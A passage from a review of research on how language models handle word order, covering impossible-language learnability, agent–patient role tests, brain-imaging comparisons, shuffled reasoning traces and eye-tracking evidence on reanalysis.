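Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a different result with the same kind of model. They applied six changes to each of nine languages, and the natural version was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Two of the changes, full reversal and swapping only the first and third tokens of each sentence, account for 14 of the other 26. According to the chain rule, full reversal should make little difference. With local shuffling, the natural version was easier in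 eight of the nine languages.

The methods differed too. Ziv and colleagues split text into whole words instead of pieces, and did not start training with a gradually rising learning rate. They accept that such choices might explain the disagreement, but argue that a good measure of how learnable a language is shouldn't depend on them. I find this objection persuasive for small differences, such as those between ordinary and reversed text, but it is less of a problem for the large differences that Kallini and colleagues found with stronger shuffles.

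Yang and colleagues also rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". Perplexity was slightly lower than for the natural languages, probably because the program that rearranged the phrases used one order without exception, while real languages allow phrases like "a beautiful five days". Even English with its own usual order applied everywhere was easier to predict than real English.

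In a more specific test, which gave a different result, each model chose between the natural and rearranged versions of a sentence. The right answer was the order used in the model's own training text. In all four languages tested, models trained on the two orders that no language uses scored lower than models trained on the natural language. Overall perplexity can therefore hide a difference in how well models have learned an order, because most words in a text have little to do with word order.

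### A scale from ordinary to reversed order

Most of these experiments shuffled tokens, which can break words apart and so disturb vocabulary as well as order. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, shuffled whole words and controlled how strongly they did so. They drew each new order π with the probability

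P(π) = e^(−θd) / Z

where d is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to get back to the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number θ sets the strength of the shuffle. "Robot the paints cat the" is two swaps away from "the robot paints the cat". With θ = 1, the program is 0.14 times as likely to draw it as the original order. Full reversal is ten swaps away and only 0.00005 times as likely. With θ = 0, all 120 orders are equally likely, and negative values favour orders close to the reverse.

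The program drew one word order for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length, so that the change could be undone. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained 1,400 small models to cover the different values of θ, and another 600 to test the effect of vocabulary size. Each model learned from 650,000 sentences from European Parliament speeches in one of ten languages.

The direction of word order matters much less than its regularity. Surprisal was highest near θ = 0, where word order was most irregular, and fell about equally towards the original order and its reverse. Matching positive and negative settings typically differed by about 6% of the rise caused by irregular order, with slightly lower surprisal on the reversed side. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead measured a forward advantage, which grew with context, but their models were far larger and read long stretches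 of reversed text rather than one reversed sentence at a time.

The researchers also asked why some languages tolerate irregular order better than others. The five languages with fairly free word order (Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish) were no more robust to shuffling as a group than English, French, Portuguese, Swedish and Danish. Shuffling might be expected to do less harm in the first group, where more orders are acceptable. Czech, for example, marks the object of a verb with an ending, so all six orders of "Robot maluje kočku" ("The robot paints the cat") are acceptable.

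Vocabulary was a better guide. Mayer Martins and colleagues used simple statistics, such as the share of the text covered by the 100 most common words, the average sentence length, and the number of different word forms. Using data from nine languages, they predicted the tenth language's surprisal across all the settings with an R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Much of that figure probably reflects the rise and fall that all the languages share. Within a single setting, the average R² was 0.79, which is a better measure of how well vocabulary explains the differences between languages. Common words mattered most for text in its original or reversed order, while word length and the number of word forms helped to explain the results when the order was irregular. The study covered only ten European languages and one source of text, and these associations don't show that vocabulary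 causes the differences.

### Orders that languages rarely use

Reversing English changes the direction of every kind of phrase together, so it keeps the links between their orders. Human languages mostly keep such links too. Languages that put the verb before its object, like English, usually also put words like "in" before the noun phrase, as in "in the house", while languages with the verb last, like Japanese, usually put them after it. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn more slowly when one such link is broken, using five altered versions each of English and Japanese. In one version of English, the preposition follows its noun phrase but verbs still come before objects.

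Xu and colleagues trained two types of model on 100 million words of each real and altered version of English and Japanese. By the end of training, perplexity was significantly worse for the altered version than for the real language in only one of ten comparisons. Over the whole of training, real English was easier to predict than all five of its altered versions, but real Japanese was not significantly easier than any of its own. When models had to choose between a sentence in the word order they were trained on and the same sentence in the other order, those trained on the real languages were more accurate in all ten comparisons, though those trained on altered versions still did far better than guessing.

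These results suggest a mild preference for common combinations of word orders, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The program that altered the text often misjudged which words to move. In samples checked by hand, between 55% and 96% of its swaps were exactly right, depending on the language and the type of swap. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these errors make the altered text less consistent, which could slow learning on its own. The statistical tests also combine scores from 12 training stages of the same six models. Those scores are not independent, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

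If the preference is real, it is relevant to Chomsky's view of universal grammar. Transformers are general learners that also work well on images and protein sequences. Xu and colleagues argue that if such learners favour common combinations, people could do so without an inborn bias specific to language. This would not show that people lack such a bias.

### Larger models

All the models trained from scratch on impossible languages were small. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching ordinary English.

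| Change | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Word counting | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Even–odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Full reversal | 1.1% | −0.5% | – |

According to the chain-rule argument, the gap should shrink as models get closer to perfect prediction for every change that can be undone, but not for random shuffling. Among the Qwen models, the gap for random shuffling grew with model size, from 33.6% to 39.3%.

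Another explanation, from Jia and colleagues, is that larger models depend less on grammar and more on meaning, and so can learn any language that preserves meaning. But a fixed shuffle also preserves meaning by their definition, and the largest model still did 17% worse on it than on English.

They conclude that large models fit Chomsky's description better than small ones do. The experiment can't fully support this, because the larger models had already learned from huge amounts of ordinary text before they were trained further on the altered versions. A model that already knows English well may only need to learn how to convert it. On the evidence so far, Chomsky's claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is close to true for reversed sentences and wrong for small models learning shuffled ones. It is untested for large models that learn an impossible language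 from scratch.

### What a finished model cannot show

A trained model's probabilities reflect both its training text and the way it learns. Leivada and colleagues applied the idea of reversal to "a glass of water cold", but their models had already learned ordinary English. A network that would have learned reversed English just as easily could therefore show the same large penalty for that phrase. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train again on text with the same content in a different order.

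Researchers who train new models can also change how the models work. Kallini and Potts point out that many current models, unlike people, have effectively perfect memory for long stretches of text. They suggest limiting that memory, which might make the models depend more on nearby words and bring their preferences closer to those of human languages. If these models then had more trouble with impossible languages but still learned English well, that would support the idea that limits on human memory help determine which word orders languages use.

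## Do models use word order to work out who did what to whom?

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and an English reader can tell who bit whom only from their order. Linguists call the one who performs an action the agent and the one who undergoes it the patient. The experiments so far mostly measured which order a model gives the higher probability. A model could prefer the usual order of adjectives and still make little use of word order to tell an agent from a patient.

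### When the words are enough

Two papers from 2021, one by Koustuv Sinha and colleagues and one by Nikolay Malkin and colleagues, reported that language models scored nearly as well on many standard tests of language understanding when the words were scrambled. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 that models trained on scrambled text still kept some information about the original order. These studies used models far smaller than today's, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the likely reason for them still affects newer experiments.

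The words of a sentence often make its meaning clear whatever their order. Someone who sees only "kicked", "ball" and "boy" will assume that the boy did the kicking. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary text contains few sentences in which such guesses are wrong. A test made from ordinary text therefore does little to distinguish a model that ignores order from one that uses it when necessary.

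### Reasoning text with its words shuffled

The same difficulty arises with text that models write themselves. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models: OLMo 3.1 (32 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (120 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion). Each model wrote out its working ten times for each of 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers altered this working and gave it back to the same model with the question, followed by the words "Thus, the answer is", so the model had to answer at once without solving the problem afresh.

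| Working given to the model | OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 91% | 89% |
| Lines in random order | 78% | 91% | 90% |
| All words in random order | 78% | 62% | 90% |
| Words replaced by randomly drawn ones | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| None | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Two of the three models did as well with every word of the working out of place as with the original. This is probably largely because the working usually contains the answer. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the correct answer is 70, and that number appears seven times in the working, whether or not the words are shuffled. When the researchers blanked out the answer in unshuffled working, GPT-OSS's score fell from 91% to 73%.

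The models were not just picking the most frequent number. In the same example, 56 occurs more often than 70. When Chen and colleagues inserted the false answer "123" up to three times as often as the true one, GPT-OSS's score on shuffled words did not fall. The models seem able to recognise a suitable answer among the numbers, perhaps with the help of the question. The researchers did not report a test that both removed the answer and shuffled all the words, so their results do not show how much a model could work out from disordered text that lacks the answer.

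The random words are a weak control. Chen and colleagues sampled them by word frequency in the reasoning text, but it is unclear whether they used each problem's text separately or pooled the texts for all the problems. Words sampled from one problem's text would usually include the answer several times, so the near-zero scores suggest that they pooled the texts. If so, the control shows only that a model needs words from the right problem.

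These results don't show that the models ignore word order, because the AIME test never requires different answers to two texts with the same words. Order matters more in programming, where subtracting a from b is not the same as subtracting b from a. On a set of programming problems, shuffling the words of the working cut OLMo's score from 56% to 0.2%, below the 8% it scored with no working. GPT-OSS fell from 50% to 31%, and DeepSeek from 63% to 27%. On multiple-choice science questions, the three models lost between 9 and 16 points.

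Chen and colleagues conclude that extracting an answer is largely independent of order above the level of words. That fits their mathematics results but is too broad for their programming results. Their own figures show that even shuffling whole lines lowered the models' programming scores by between 2 and 10 points, though they describe the drop as less than half a point in every domain. The models they tested are fairly recent, so the results are good evidence that present-day models can tolerate a great deal of disorder when the answer does not depend on order.

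### "The laptop bought the teacher"

A better test uses sentences in which only word order determines who did what to whom. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compares the probabilities of sentences before and after swapping the agent and patient.

Kauf and colleagues tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), all trained to predict words and none instruction-tuned. Their main set has 128 sentence pairs with a person and a lifeless thing, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Swapping the nouns in these pairs usually produces an impossible event. Another 129 pairs have two living participants, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where the swapped event is merely unlikely. The models almost always gave the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one.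 They were less consistent about likely and unlikely events, though still better than guessing.

The result for impossible events shows that the models' probabilities depend on which noun fills which role, but a model could produce this result without knowing much about teachers or laptops. Words for lifeless things seldom come just before "bought", and a model could learn this by generalising from similar words, much as Pereira's model did with its classes. Both "nanny" and "boy" are common before verbs for human actions, so this shortcut does not help there, and a model has to have learned who usually tutors whom.

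Kauf and colleagues also used passive sentences, in which the agent comes last, as in "The laptop was bought by the teacher". The models' scores for a passive sentence generally agreed with their scores for the active version. A model that always took the first noun as the agent would have given a higher score to "The teacher was bought by the laptop", so the models must have been using more than the order of the nouns. The scores agreed less well for sentences with similar meanings but different words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". This suggests the scores depend partly on the particular words.

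The weaker result for unlikely events may be only partly a failure. Kauf and colleagues note that how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. People tend to write about surprising events, such as a man biting a dog rather than a dog biting a man. A model that predicted text perfectly might therefore give some unlikely events a higher probability than their ordinary counterparts. Some of the models' errors also occurred on sentences that people found ambiguous.

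Michaelov and colleagues point out that the better sentence in these pairs always describes a typical event, so the pairs do not test whether a model can rank an impossible event below a merely unlikely one. In their own test, which did not swap roles, models often failed to do this when the impossible word was related to the context.

These probabilities also do not directly show how a model interprets a sentence. A model may give "The boy tutored the nanny" a low probability because it correctly identifies the boy as the tutor and has learned that boys rarely tutor nannies. It may also do so because it has learned that "boy" rarely comes before "tutored", without linking the nanny to the role of pupil. Separating these explanations requires asking the model who tutored whom or examining its internal activations.

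### How much room roles take up inside a model

Denning and colleagues examined the activations of four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive sentence that describes the same event, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and an active sentence that swaps the roles, "The author saved the lawyer". If a model's activations mainly reflected who did what to whom, they should be most alike for the original sentence and its passive version.

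In all four models, the activations for the original sentence had a higher cosine similarity to those for the reversed event than to those for the passive version. People instead rated the original as more similar to the passive version. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is 1 if they point the same way. It shows how much of their activations two sentences share, but it can miss important information that makes up only a small part of them.

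Suppose a model's activations for a sentence are 100 numbers, each either 1 or −1. Ninety-nine of them record the words and the type of sentence, and one records which noun is the agent. Swapping who did what to whom changes only that number, so the cosine similarity between the two sentences' activations is (99 − 1)/100, or 0.98. By this measure the sentences are almost identical, although anyone who knew which number to read could tell them apart every time.

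Denning and colleagues therefore also checked whether any part of the activations held information about roles. They wrote 1,200 sentences using 12 structures, including "The man gave the milk to the woman" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a simple classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and patient or had them swapped, and tested it on structures it had not seen. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

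Denning and colleagues got better results from BERT's attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on each of the others. A classifier using the best head reached 79%. In that head, verbs drew more on the agent than on the patient in most structures, wherever the agent stood in the sentence. BERT must therefore have learned something about roles from predicting missing words. The researchers conclude that models can work out who did what to whom, but that this information only weakly influences their representations. They could not run the attention test on the other three models, which look only at earlier words. They also deliberately left out models trained on human feedback, so the study provides little evidence about current assistants.

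### Comparing models with the brain

Several studies have found that transformers predict people's brain activity better than simple word vectors do. But ordinary sentences with different meanings usually contain different words, so a model can match the brain fairly well without representing sentence structure. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, *eLife*, October 2026) describes an experiment designed to keep models from relying on these differences in vocabulary.

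The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, and the sentences in each group shared many words. One group began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some of its other sentences added details or replaced a word, while others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty-nine native English speakers read the sentences during fMRI, which measures changes in blood flow in the brain. The researchers excluded seven for poor answers to questions about the sentences and two for moving too much, which left 30. Each sentence appeared four times, but five of the participants had only six usable scanning runs out of eight.

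For every pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues calculated how similar the resulting brain activity was. They then did the same with several computational models and measured the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A high correlation means that sentences with similar brain activity also have similar representations in the model. The four main approaches were:

- an average of the vectors of the words in a sentence, which ignores their order
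- transformers, represented by the average result for five systems that turn a sentence into a vector
- a graph that links the parts of a sentence according to their relations
- a role-based model, for which GPT-4 labelled parts of each sentence as agent, patient, verb, time and so on

The role-based model compares two sentences role by role. For the cameraman sentences, it compares the agents, "cameraman" and "director", instead of mixing all the words together. It gives the verb, agent and patient more weight than details such as time and place, so swapping the roles lowers the similarity considerably.

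Over all 5,778 pairs, transformers matched brain activity no better than the plain average of word vectors did. Most of these pairs describe different events in different words, so word order was rarely needed to tell them apart. The result was different for the 918 pairs within the same group. The table shows the correlations for these pairs with activity in the brain's language areas and with the average ratings of 502 people who judged online how similar the sentences were in meaning.

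| Approach | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role-based model | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked for a rating | not tested | 0.838 |

The correlations are negative because the word average and the transformers treated swapped sentences as very similar, while those sentences produced relatively dissimilar brain activity. The transformers did much better than the word average but worse than the two approaches that represent structure explicitly. Fodor and colleagues predicted the ranking of the word average, the transformers and the role-based model before running the study, which makes the result more convincing. The correlations with brain activity are small, partly because individual brain scans are noisy.

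Fodor described the larger question in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, Dolan's (2026) report on the study for the news site PsyPost, as whether models understand language as people do or only combine memorised phrases. The experiment answers a narrower question about how the representations are organised. Fodor and colleagues emphasise that it does not show that transformers fail to represent roles, and acknowledge that large models can interpret sentence structure correctly.

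Their data give three good reasons not to take a poor match with brain activity to mean poor understanding. First, GPT-4's ratings of the sentence pairs agreed with people's better than any other method did. Second, the role-based model, which matched the brain best, relies on GPT-4 to identify the agent and the patient, so a language model supplied the information that the transformers' sentence vectors seemed to capture poorly. Third, people's own ratings had a correlation of almost zero with brain activity on the 918 pairs. If a poor match meant poor understanding, the raters would not have understood the sentences either. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the ratings and brain activity differed partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one at a time.

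A reviewer of the first version of the study, *When word order matters*, similarly argued that a transformer's vector may contain much information besides roles, so a low correlation does not mean that the roles are missing. The researchers agreed, and replied that their claim was only about which sentences lie close together in the representations. Another reviewer pointed out that the result can depend on the similarity measure. In the published version, two ways of comparing the same graphs still gave very different correlations with brain activity. The graph approach also matched the visual cortex better than the language areas, so some of its success may come from how the sentences look on the screen.

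The study provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026. The five transformers in the main comparison include BERT-like models and an older OpenAI system that produces vectors for whole sentences. Fodor and colleagues also examined the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 layer by layer and found negative correlations in most layers. GPT-4 was the only large chat model, and they could test only its answers, not its internal representations. A current model could quite possibly show the same pattern in its activations and still answer almost every question about the cameraman correctly.

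### Reading on and reading again

Word order can also briefly mislead a reader. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most readers first take the dog to be what the hiker found. At "was", they have to revise that reading, because the hiker found out something about the dog. Adding "that" after "found" prevents the mistake. According to surprisal theory, the extra difficulty at "was" comes entirely from how unexpected the word is, so a language model's surprisal should predict it.

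In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eye-tracking data from 368 readers. They first used ordinary sentences from news and novels to estimate how reading changes with each extra bit of surprisal. They then used this to predict how much harder the misleading sentences would be to read than unambiguous versions. They repeated this with 409 sets of surprisals from six families of models.

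The table shows the average increase in difficulty for three types of misleading sentence, at the word that reveals the mistake. The last column gives GPT-2's prediction in the first row and the largest prediction from any model in the other two.

| Measure | Readers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes move back | 92% more | 8% more |
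| Time until the eyes get past the word, after moving back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal therefore predicts the extra time fairly well when readers carry on, but not how often they go back or how long they spend rereading. At the following word, the extra time after going back was 584 milliseconds, about 20 times the largest prediction.

Timkey and colleagues show that no plausible surprisal could close this gap. Their most generous estimate was 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and the highest surprisal of any word in the test sentences, from the model with the strongest effect, was 25 bits. Even if the same word had no surprisal in the clear version, the predicted difference would be 25 × 12.4 = 310 milliseconds. A different formula for converting surprisal into reading time would not help either, because after words of 12 to 15 bits, readers who went back spent an average of 802 milliseconds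 in ordinary sentences but 1,840 in misleading ones.

The researchers suggest that readers go back because their first interpretation has failed and they need to rebuild it. In the hiker sentence, they have to give the dog a new role. Surprisal matches part of human reading but leaves out this revision, so a model's surprisal at "was" does not show whether the model has revised the dog's role.

Models differ from readers here, but they do not necessarily understand less. A transformer can use all the earlier words in its context each time it processes a new one, so it does not need to look back through the sentence as a reader does. But Timkey and colleagues also tested models with limited memory and others trained with explicit sentence structure, and neither kind predicted rereading much better.

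The models tested were all trained to predict text, and none was a current assistant. Those with more parameters and more training text predicted smaller effects and so matched readers less well, which makes surprisals from today's larger models unlikely to explain rereading. This trend is not evidence that larger models are worse at working out who did what to whom. One could test that by asking a model whether the hiker had found a dog or found out something about one, and comparing its answers with those of people who had read the same sentence.
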